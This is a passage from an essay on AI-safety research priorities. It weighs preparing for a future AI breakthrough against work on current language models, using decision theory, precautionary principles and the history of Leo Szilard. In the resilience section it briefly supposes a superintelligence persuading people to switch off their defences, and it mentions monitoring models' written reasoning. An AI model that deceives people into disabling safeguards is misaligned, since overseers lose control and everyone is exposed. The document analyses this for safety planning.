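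Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason: evidence usually isn't precise enough to determine the probability of a very improbable outcome. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, but he could as easily have said 1 in a quadrillion, and he couldn't tell from what he knows which was right.

The main difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose there are ten possible conceptual breakthroughs, each with a 0.5% chance of producing dangerous AI, and at most one of them will happen. Someone who ignores every probability below 1% will ignore all ten if they are listed separately, but will have to take the same risk seriously if they are grouped as "a breakthrough", with a combined probability of 5%.

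In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) illustrates the problem with a game. A machine picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some large number, and the player receives that many dollars. If the top number is 1,000, there are 1,002 possible results, each with a probability just under 0.1%. The player wins about $500 on average and can lose at most a dollar. Yet someone who ignores results with a probability below 1% would ignore every possible result and see no reason to play.

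The continuation scenario can also be divided into versions that each seem too unlikely to matter. If its 95% probability is split equally among 200 versions, which differ in which company builds the AI, in which year and how it goes wrong, each has a probability of less than 0.5%. Someone who dismisses breakthroughs one at a time but treats continuation as a single scenario is applying two different rules.

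Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the idea, called tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, except to break ties. An outcome is in one of these ends if the total probability of outcomes at least as bad, or of outcomes at least as good, is below the threshold. Ten breakthroughs that all end in extinction are equally bad, so they share a place in the ranking and most of their combined 5% counts, whether they are listed separately or together.

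But on this view, a chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is just above it. The view also still requires people to take long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, a person must give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of something sufficiently large, which is hardly less reckless than taking the gambles the threshold rules out.

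Dividing breakthroughs is legitimate because some kinds of preparation cover more of them than others. A theory of how to make one particular design safe may be useful only if that design arrives, so the right probability to use is 0.5%. A testing rule that applies to any dangerous system, or a researcher trained to change subject quickly, might help with any of the ten designs, so the right probability is 5%. Other things being equal, general preparation is ten times as likely to be needed.

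### Whether breakthroughs are a Pascalian case

A 5% chance is 500 trillion times as large as the probability Pascal assigned to his mugger's promise. People wear seat belts and insure their houses against much less probable disasters without being considered fanatical. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) objects that people have stretched "Pascal's mugging" to cover any argument that involves low probabilities and huge stakes. Using the phrase to dismiss a 5% chance of extinction would be an example. Intuition is also a poor guide here. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

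A more serious worry concerns the difference that one person makes. A researcher who prepares for a breakthrough doesn't remove a 5% risk. At best she makes it slightly less likely that the breakthrough ends in disaster. Suppose that a year of her work would prevent catastrophe with a chance of 1 in 100,000 if the breakthrough scenario happens. On current systems, where she would be one of many, suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000,000 if the continuation scenario happens. Then:

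| | Probability of the scenario | Her chance of making the difference in it | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 0.05 | 1/100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Continuation | 0.95 | 1/1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,050,000 |

With these invented numbers she should work on current systems, because that is nearly twice as likely to make the difference as preparing for a breakthrough. If her chance in the breakthrough scenario were 1 in 50,000, preparation would be slightly more likely to do so. Either way, both overall chances are around one in a million. If that is too small to count, she should give up both kinds of work and perhaps raise money for malaria nets. Ignoring small chances would favour current systems only if the threshold fell between 1 in 2,000,000 and 1 in 1,050,000, and nobody has a reason to put it there.

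It is also doubtful that a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference is too small to count. If a million people each had such a chance and all ignored it, together they would give up a very good chance of preventing the catastrophe. This is the same problem about division, applied to people instead of outcomes. Wilkinson similarly argues that how the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, and if they all take good long shots, some will pay off. This is a reply to Monton, who argues that people live only once and so may never see their long shots pay off. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such causes to voting rather than to a mugging, because one vote almost never decides an election but many people still think it worth casting.

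The seat-belt comparison has limits. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts the claim of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who defend concern for the far future, that it isn't fanatical to wear a seat belt against a very small risk. But it adds that this doesn't mean a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff justifies every sacrifice. That is right, since putting on a seat belt takes a few seconds and a research career takes decades, though the same is true of a career in language-model safety.

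The effect of ignoring small probabilities also depends on what the threshold applies to. Suppose the overall chance of extinction is 10% and her year of work lowers it to 9.99995%. A person who ignores only improbable outcomes would still consider extinction, and would count the small reduction as a small good. Her work counts for nothing only if the threshold applies to the difference she makes. According to a summary, Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* reaches the related conclusion that discounting small probabilities need not stop people from caring about the far future.

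Some arguments from existential risk are Pascal's muggings. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) describes a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint. He has no magic powers and relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that everyday actions affect it. His argument is suspicious because nobody can say how buying the pint would help. A researcher who can explain how her work would make a new kind of AI safer has a much stronger case. But if she has no idea what the AI will look like, her explanation will lack detail, and her estimate of the chance that her work helps will deserve less trust than one backed by some evidence.

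### When the estimate itself is weak

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticised donors who rely on explicit expected-value formulas. He proposed combining each estimate with a prior, which is what one would expect of a similar project before seeing the estimate. The weaker the support for the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior.

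If both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the adjusted estimate is

(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, *x* is the new estimate and *e* is the standard deviation of its error. Suppose that projects of this kind typically do 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1, and that somebody estimates that a new project will do 100. If the estimate's standard deviation is 50, it gets only 1/2,501 of the weight, and the adjusted figure is about 1.04. If its standard deviation is 5, it gets 1/26 of the weight, and the adjusted figure is about 4.8.

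Unlike the objection from smallness, this adjustment can favour one kind of work over the other. With the same prior, suppose that a year on current systems has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, while a year on breakthroughs has an estimated value of 30 with a standard deviation of 10. If these estimates are taken literally, breakthrough work is three times as good. After the adjustment, work on current systems is worth 1.9 and breakthrough work about 1.3. *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2022), a reader's summary of the post, describes the method as a general defence against Pascal's mugging when an argument seems wrong and has little evidence behind it.

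The optimizer's curse is another reason to distrust the highest estimate. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains that people who always choose the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased, because the highest one has probably benefited from a lucky error. If ten projects are all worth nothing, and each is estimated with an error whose standard deviation is 1, the best-looking one will seem to be worth about 1.5 on average. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* (2019) lists Karnofsky's post among the proposed solutions. A funder who searches many exotic AI designs for the one where preparation looks most valuable is especially exposed to the curse, because estimates about exotic designs have large errors.

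How far to pull an estimate down depends heavily on the prior. In the worked case, an estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of 5 lies about 19 standard deviations from the value expected under the prior. A sensible person would doubt the prior, or the estimate's claimed precision, before accepting the adjusted estimate of 4.8.

The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. The value of research could easily vary by factors of ten or a hundred, in which case it makes more sense to apply the formula to logarithms. With a prior centred on 1 and a standard deviation of one factor of ten, an estimate of 100 with the same uncertainty falls to 10. If the estimate is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, it falls to about 2.5. Both results are far above 1.04. The case for speculative work after the adjustment therefore depends on a judgement about how often projects turn out to be enormously better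 than average.

The estimated value of work on current systems also needs adjusting, perhaps by nearly as much. Researchers can test whether a safety method makes a language model behave better, but not how much this lowers the chance of extinction, which is the figure used in the comparison. Karnofsky's argument favours work on current systems only to the extent that estimates of its value are better supported.

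### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

The argument so far has let advocates choose how large a value to put on avoiding extinction. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the usual values are far too large. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, also by Thorstad, quotes an estimate that the future could contain 10^16 human lives, equivalent to a billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, for a billion years. On that estimate, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

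His first complaint is that such estimates focus on cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time over the whole period, whereas people today can mostly affect the risk in their own century. A billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long at a constant level of risk, the risk per century must be below about 1.8 in a million. An estimate of 1% for this century is thousands of times higher.

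He also objects that the estimates ignore background risk, the danger from all other sources, including later ones. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity would then complete four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, would raise that average to five. If the risk were 2% per century, the average would rise from 49 to 50. Either way, complete success adds one century. In an earlier paper, *High risk, low reward*, which Riley Harris summarises for the EA Forum, Thorstad argues that severe risk can make reducing it less valuable than people suppose, because humanity probably won't last long afterwards.

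Thorstad's remaining complaint is that the estimates tend to assume about as many people as the Earth could support, when there may be far fewer.

Thorstad's critics mostly reply that the risk may not stay constant. Suppose it is 20% this century and then falls to 0.01% per century, perhaps because people learn to manage dangerous technology. Removing this century's risk would then be worth 2,000 extra centuries on average. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a fall. But even someone who gives it a 1% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% forever, should value removing this century's risk at about 21 centuries instead of one, and 1% is too large to count as a Pascalian probability. *Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related reply, quoting Beckstead's remark that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving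 a billion years.

The same critique discusses the 0.1% annual extinction risk that the economist Nicholas Stern used, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks is at least ten times too high. A risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity about 1,000 more years on average, and 0.01% gives about 10,000. Someone who finds both figures equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, much more than Stern's figure implies. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model behind this debate to risks that change over time and to protective measures that last for different periods.

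*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) cites an estimate of 10^52 future lives. A correction of several orders of magnitude seems to hardly matter against a number that large, but a reply that relies on the number's size is uncomfortably close to Pascal's mugging. The possibility that risk will fall is a better answer because it doesn't depend on an extreme number.

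Most of Thorstad's objections don't affect the choice between breakthroughs and current systems, because they lower the value of preventing extinction equally in both scenarios. They matter much more to someone choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. Background risk does affect the choice slightly, because a breakthrough could still come after humanity has survived language models. If there is a 10% chance that a later kind of AI would destroy everyone, surviving language models is worth about 10% less.

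## Precautionary arguments and their limits

Expected-value calculations require a probability for each scenario, and nobody has a reliable one for an idea that nobody has had yet. Precautionary reasoning is meant to provide a way to decide without that probability.

### A low bar for attention

Price wrote his essay after a *Nature* editorial dismissed talk of an AI doomsday. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He concludes that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. Emergency departments accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is so much worse, and criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. With extinction, the worst mistake is to dismiss a real danger, so Price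 puts the burden on people who want to set the risk aside. He thinks even AI experts should have to show that they have seriously considered the chance of being wrong.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals that failed, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, but NASA officials objected and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price wants a much stricter standard for AI, based on airline safety. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He treats this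 as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could end the species.

Even an unlikely breakthrough easily exceeds the extinction-risk limit of 1 in 10 million. If a breakthrough had a 10% chance of causing extinction, it would stay under the limit only if its own probability were below 1 in a million, and nobody knows enough about future AI research to be that sure it won't happen. But language models exceed the limit too, and engineered pandemics probably do as well, so the limit can't be used to rank the many risks that exceed it.

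The burden of proof doesn't help rank risks, because it falls only on people who dismiss a risk, not on people who take it seriously but work on something else. Price accepts that time and money are finite. He recommends a community that covers both short-term and long-term risks but doesn't suggest how many people should work on each.

*Challenger* is also an imperfect comparison. Price notes that the engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas AI researchers are less directly connected to AGI. The connection is weaker still for a conceptual breakthrough, since nobody has designed anything. The engineers also knew to postpone the launch until the weather was warmer, but someone who fears an unknown kind of AI has no equivalent event to postpone.

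### Forms of the precautionary principle

Unlike Price's rule, which is mainly about which risks to take seriously, the precautionary principle is about what to do. According to Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004), countries around the North Sea adopted a version of the principle in 1987 to control pollution. The paper builds on the work of the philosopher Neil Manson, who found three parts in every version: a possible harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy.

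The best-known version of the precautionary principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that when serious or irreversible environmental damage is threatened, governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Turner and Hartzell point out that this requires very little, since anyone who does nothing for some other reason complies with it. Applied to AI, the Rio wording would stop a funder from rejecting breakthrough research merely because nobody can prove that a breakthrough is coming, but the funder could still reject it on the grounds that work on language models does more good per dollar. Because the wording covers only cost-effective measures, the funder would also still need the cost-effectiveness calculations that the principle seemed to avoid.

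The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a reading by the philosopher Daniel Steel that gives such weak versions more force. He treats them as a rule against any decision method that leads to inaction whenever the evidence is uncertain. A foundation that considered only projects with a numerical probability of success would break this rule.

A stronger version of the precautionary principle, from the 1998 Wingspread conference, calls for precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. An idea nobody has had yet has no proposer to bear that burden. A regulator could ask laboratories that look for new architectures to show that their work is safe, but the laboratories could hardly do so before knowing what they will find. Turner and Hartzell see a similar problem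 with choosing precautions. People can't identify the most effective one without some understanding of how the harm would come about, and the principle is meant for cases where they lack that understanding. The relevance factor measures much the same difficulty.

Some philosophers make the principle more exact with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. As a general rule it is too cautious. If one option gives 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another gives 15 or 5, maximin selects the option that gives 7 or 6. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

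- people cannot know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. It needs a cautious option whose worst outcome is tolerable, as when a householder buys insurance. Estimates of the chance of an AI breakthrough are certainly unreliable, and the danger may well be realistic, but a researcher has no such cautious option. Whether she prepares for a breakthrough or works on language models, the worst outcome is extinction, so maximin doesn't favour either.

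Minimax regret can. The regret of a choice is how much worse it does than the best choice for the scenario that actually happens, and the rule is to keep the largest possible regret as small as possible. The researcher in the opening example lowered the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million if she worked on current systems and dangerous AI came through them. If she prepared for a breakthrough and it came, she lowered the chance by 50 in a million when the relevance factor was one half. Her regrets, in chances per million, are:

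| | Regret if dangerous AI comes through the current paradigm | Regret if it comes through a breakthrough | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on current systems | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Prepare for a breakthrough | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret therefore favours preparation, although the expected-value calculation favoured current systems when the chance of a breakthrough was 10%. But minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it would still favour preparation if the chance were one in a billion. People are uncertain about future AI research, but they know enough not to treat a breakthrough and continuation alike.

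*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* discusses a milder kind of caution, in which people who cannot assign sharp probabilities may decide as if the unfavourable ones were correct. If the researcher thinks the chance of a breakthrough is between 1% and 20% and acts as if it were 20%, preparation is worth 10 in a million and work on current systems 8, so she should prepare. This argument is better than minimax regret because it doesn't discard what she knows. However, it treats a breakthrough as the unfavourable case, which makes sense only if AI built on one would be more dangerous than AI built on the current paradigm. Her estimate of relevance is also uncertain, and a consistent pessimist would lower it. At a relevance factor of 0.2, preparation is worth only 4 in a million.

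The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has both attacked the precautionary principle and defended a version of it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he rejects the strong form, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He argues that this form is paralysing because regulation and inaction both carry risks, so the principle forbids both.

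*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, for three reasons: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses; politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later; and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities. The point about delay is especially relevant to a breakthrough that may be decades away. But the point about expected value is a reason to calculate it properly, and someone who has done so and chosen to prioritise work on language models hasn't overlooked it.

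Another of Sunstein's proposals fits better. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he suggests that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they buy an "option" to prevent it later. This means spending something now and leaving the main decision until people know more. Suppose ten language-model researchers each spend a tenth of their time keeping up with neuroscience. This takes one researcher-year per year, and if a brainlike AI appears, all ten can start work on it at once. If none appears within twenty years, they will have spent twenty researcher-years. Ten people working full time on the theory of brainlike AI would have spent two hundred.

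### When both sides can end in catastrophe

Manson objects to what he calls the catastrophe principle, on which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require precautions. Turner and Hartzell compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. A standard reply is that God might instead punish people who believe for that reason. Likewise, Manson argues, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe in the long run. Someone who prepares for a breakthrough might publish the insight that makes it possible, or use up time in which she could have found a fatal flaw in a language model.

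Defenders of precaution usually reply that a catastrophe must be credible before it counts. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as an analogy with known cases. He doesn't require a probability, and he allows that a threat may be plausible even if it is almost certain not to happen. Byrnes's brainlike AI probably passes this test, because human brains already show that such a learner is possible. Fear of an unspecified design with unspecified powers has much less support. But the standard of evidence can't be very high. Turner and Hartzell warn that if people had to understand a threat well before the precautionary principle applied, it would no longer apply under scientific uncertainty, which is the situation it was meant for.

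A disaster caused by neglected language models is plausible enough to pass the credibility test. Defenders of precaution answer Sunstein's charge of paralysis by pointing out that, in environmental cases, the harms from acting and not acting are usually unequal. Acting on asbestos mostly cost money, while waiting caused lung disease. But when a researcher chooses between working on breakthroughs and working on language models, neglecting either could lead to extinction. She also has better evidence about language models, because she can observe how they fail and check whether a remedy works. Precaution therefore supports working on present systems at least as strongly as it supports turning to breakthroughs.

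In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that anyone can defend one more safety expense by pointing to an improbable catastrophe, so the argument can justify almost any level of spending. The downsides of precaution are easy to underrate because they are often diffuse and delayed. Their concern extends beyond research budgets to premature regulation that burdens small firms, blocks useful defensive tools or discourages research whose results are then never seen.

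### Waiting for proof

The best precautionary argument for preparing now is that if people wait until they are certain a dangerous development is coming, it will be too late to prepare. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this the evidence dilemma, a term from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. They compare waiting to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. They add that much of the preparation they recommend would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary.

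They discuss an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and technology advances very fast, and they think this is more likely than not this century. A breakthrough that departs from the current paradigm is, by assumption, unlikely, so precautions against it must cost much less to be worthwhile. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10 if the danger arrives. At a probability of 50%, it saves 5 units on average and is clearly worthwhile. At 5%, it saves only half a unit on average, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

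The claim that preparation costs little fits institutions best of the four kinds. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of if-then commitments, in which a company or government promises to adopt certain protections if tests reveal a dangerous capability. Until that happens, the main cost is designing and running the tests. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and a breakthrough wouldn't necessarily speed up the negotiations, so the work has to start early. Monitoring is also fairly cheap, since a small team can follow new architectures.

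Keeping people in reserve takes more resources, but the commitment can still be modest if they spend most of their time on other work. Training them takes years, which is a reason to start before anyone needs them. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for some technologies, such as nanotechnology, but would still like at least some people to develop expertise in them.

The precautionary argument fits theoretical safety work worst, because such work takes skilled people away from other work for years and its results may be useless if a different kind of AI arrives. Future AI may also do much of it faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value, because far more will be done later. The same may be true of safety theory. Trustworthy AI systems based on the current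 paradigm could help people understand a new design if they can already do good research when the breakthrough comes. That help won't be available if the breakthrough itself produces the first AI that can do such research.

Early theory is therefore most valuable if the breakthrough comes before language models are capable and reliable enough to help develop the theory. They are improving quickly, so they may reach that point soon. But a researcher who leaves the theory to future AI is assuming that work on the current paradigm will make such assistants safe. This is another reason to do that work, which helps whether or not the breakthrough comes.

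### Preparation for many kinds of AI

People who can't decide between scenarios may prefer measures that are useful in several. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments develop four things they think will be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a fundamentally different paradigm: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability, and forums for international coordination. They expect these measures to last because the measures build institutions and don't depend on a particular technical architecture. They admit that many of the preparations they describe would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. The recommendation is a judgement, not an experimental result, and language models did the primary drafting of the report, which human researchers directed, revised and checked.

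Evaluation work on current AI systems could plausibly remain useful after a conceptual breakthrough, but this depends on the type of test. A team that tests whether a system can break into a computer network could run much the same test on a brainlike AI. A team that looks for warning signs in a language model's written reasoning might have nothing to read. Governments that want their evaluators to be useful after a breakthrough should make sure that some tests depend only on what a system does.

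Monitoring could also miss a conceptual breakthrough. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone suggest asking experts to map the milestones on the way to transformative AI and show which ones lead to others. A milestone that opens the way to many others is a "canary", after the birds that warned miners of bad air. But experts draw the map from what they already know, and a new idea might take a route that isn't on it. Abilities may be better canaries than methods. An AI that learned a difficult skill from a few examples, using very little computing power, would be worth investigating however it worked.

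Sarma and colleagues propose watching several kinds of indicators, including novel reasoning, the automation of AI research and spending on computing power. Spending would reveal little about a breakthrough that needs only a few machines. Tests of reasoning would detect it only after somebody had built the system and let others test it. An earlier warning requires following the ideas themselves.

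A warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that people don't become complacent when progress comes in modest steps. Sarma and colleagues also want triggers for reassessing plans, but are cautious about "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A trip wire for an unknown design would be even harder to specify. A realistic aim would be to require a named group of people to look at anything strange within days of its appearance.

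In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience. They doubt that AI will escape human control in the way existential-risk researchers fear, and they worry that policies designed to prevent this, such as restricting advanced AI to a few companies, create single points of failure. They prefer to strengthen society's ability to absorb many kinds of shocks. For instance, defenders can repair software vulnerabilities faster or make it harder to obtain the materials for a biological weapon. These measures work whether an attacker uses a language model or something nobody has thought of.

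Resilience is a good response to breakthroughs that give people dangerous new tools, but a much weaker one to a superintelligence that could attack many defences at once or persuade people to switch them off. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a system is unlikely, but it is often what worries people who prioritise breakthroughs. Resilience might slow it down and give people time to respond, which could help a great deal if the danger develops over months but much less if it develops in days.

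The value of general preparation is also weaker support than it seems for the claim that breakthroughs deserve priority. Suppose a government evaluation team is worth 10 units in the continuation scenario and 8 in the breakthrough scenario, and a breakthrough has a 5% chance. The team's expected value is 9.5 + 0.4, or 9.9 units, and the breakthrough scenario contributes only about 4% of it. Anyone who would fund the team for 9.9 units would also fund it for the 9.5 that come from the continuation scenario. Breakthroughs should instead influence the details of the preparation. For example, a legislator who is already writing a testing rule can base it on dangerous abilities with little extra effort.

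### Research that hastens a breakthrough

Preparation could also make a breakthrough more likely. Someone who wants to give a brainlike AI safe motives has to understand how it would learn, and that understanding may be much of what a company needs to build one. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the order in which AI paradigms appear is not fully inevitable, and that chance plays a large part in which projects attract major investment. If so, a persuasive paper on the dangers of an obscure design could lead someone to fund that design.

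If research makes a breakthrough more likely, the harm this does depends on how dangerous the AI it replaces would have been. Suppose, with invented figures, that a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening and would end in catastrophe 20% of the time, while continuing with current methods has a 95% chance and would end in catastrophe 10% of the time. The overall risk is 10.5%. A research programme that cuts the danger from a breakthrough to 19% lowers the overall risk to 10.45%. But if the programme also raises the chance of a breakthrough to 6%, the overall risk becomes 10.54%, slightly higher than without the programme. The programme breaks even if it raises the chance to about 5.6%. If AI built on the breakthrough were no more dangerous than the AI it replaced, making the breakthrough more likely would do no harm in this calculation.

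The calculation leaves out timing. An earlier breakthrough gives everyone less time to prepare, but it might also be less abrupt. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster progress in algorithms now could make a later intelligence explosion slower, because less room for improvement in software would remain when it began. Similarly, a new idea that arrives before laboratories have built even larger data centres can't be scaled up as far at once. Any company could misuse this argument to justify going faster. The argument also requires the new idea to be weak enough at first for people to learn from it safely.

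One response is to do the research but not publish it. The physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep work on nuclear fission secret, and in 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit, said it would keep most of its new results private by default. Secrecy may delay others, but only until they find the same idea or somebody leaks it. It also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't check the work. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, early work is valuable because it attracts later work, and unpublished results attract very little.

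Researchers can withhold only part of their work. They might publish a test for dangerous motives without the learning method that inspired it, or show a sensitive result to a few reviewers before deciding who else should see it. They should set rules for sharing results before starting, since it is hard to judge a discovery's dangers fairly while hoping for credit for it. Training people and writing laws about dangerous abilities carry much less risk of hastening a breakthrough, because neither requires anyone to work out how to build the AI. Monitoring carries some risk, since a well-researched public list of the most promising new designs would also be useful to investors.

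## The historical record of unexpected ideas

Szilard's campaign for secrecy was part of a longer effort to prepare the world for the nuclear chain reaction, which he thought of more than five years before anyone discovered fission, the process that makes it work. People have since cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology, acted early and reduced the risk.

### Szilard's warning

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a possible way to do it while crossing a street in London, reportedly the next day. He realised that if a neutron (an uncharged particle) could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on. A large enough lump of the right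 element might then run a power station or destroy a city.

Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and persuaded the government to keep it secret. Alex Wellerstein, a historian who writes the nuclear-secrecy blog Restricted Data, finds that the patent describes neither a bomb nor, really, a reactor. Szilard didn't know which element to use. His main example involved carbon and beryllium and relied on neutrons bound in pairs, which nobody had shown to exist. Wellerstein thinks a physicist of the time could reasonably have dismissed it.

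In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. British physicists dismissed the idea. Spencer Weart's history *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reports that leading physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions Szilard then had in mind, and found secrecy alien to science.

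By the end of 1938 Szilard himself seems to have lost hope. He then learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium with neutrons, a process called fission. According to an editorial note in his *Reminiscences*, on 26 January 1939 he cancelled a letter from the previous month and reinstated the patent.

Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" In March 1939 both men's experiments showed that each fission releases about two neutrons, and Szilard felt sure that the world was "headed for grief", as OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an American government history, quotes him. He and his friends then won over the Columbia group, another American laboratory and two prominent British physicists to secrecy. Even Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted that it would work.

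The French group under Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to withhold its results. Szilard had told them in February to expect a cable, but none came for weeks. They had probably also seen a mistaken press report that Americans had already published the main result. On 22 April they published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries then started official research programmes.

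### What the warning achieved

In August 1939 Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons. But according to TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first*, the government's new uranium committee began by offering $6,000 for graphite, and not much happened for the next two years.

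Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions. She found that the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Szilard wanted the patent either to keep the technology secret or to draw the military's attention to it, but it did neither. His efforts at secrecy probably slowed the German project somewhat, but this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI notes that nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

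Weart gives the later secrecy more credit. In 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard wanted them to withhold the figure. Fermi objected angrily, but the senior physicist at Columbia eventually sided with Szilard. German scientists measured the same quantity incorrectly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. That summer, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Ernest Lawrence, another leading physicist, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

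The measures that worked therefore came after fission was public knowledge and a war had begun. Before that, the years of warning had mainly left one man, Szilard, unusually well prepared. Wellerstein concludes that Szilard didn't have to catch up when the news of fission arrived, because he had already thought through much of the problem. In the terms used earlier, his theory had a low relevance factor, but he was very useful as a person in reserve.

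Szilard also had time to do useful work after fission was discovered. The first bomb came more than six years later and took an industrial project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. If an AI breakthrough needed similar resources, people could do a lot after it became known. If it needed only a few machines, someone in Szilard's position might not have the time to act that he still had in 1940.

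Even if Szilard's preparation had clearly succeeded, it couldn't show that such preparation is usually worthwhile. People remember him because the chain reaction turned out to be real. Suppose he had been one of a hundred scientists in the 1930s who each spent six years preparing for a different revolutionary weapon, and only his weapon had arrived. Historians would still write about him, but a funder who supported all hundred would have paid for 600 years of work to get six useful ones. Nobody has compiled a list of the people who prepared for inventions that never came. The record may also be biased in the other direction, because a warning that stopped a weapon altogether might leave little to remember.

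### How often technology jumps

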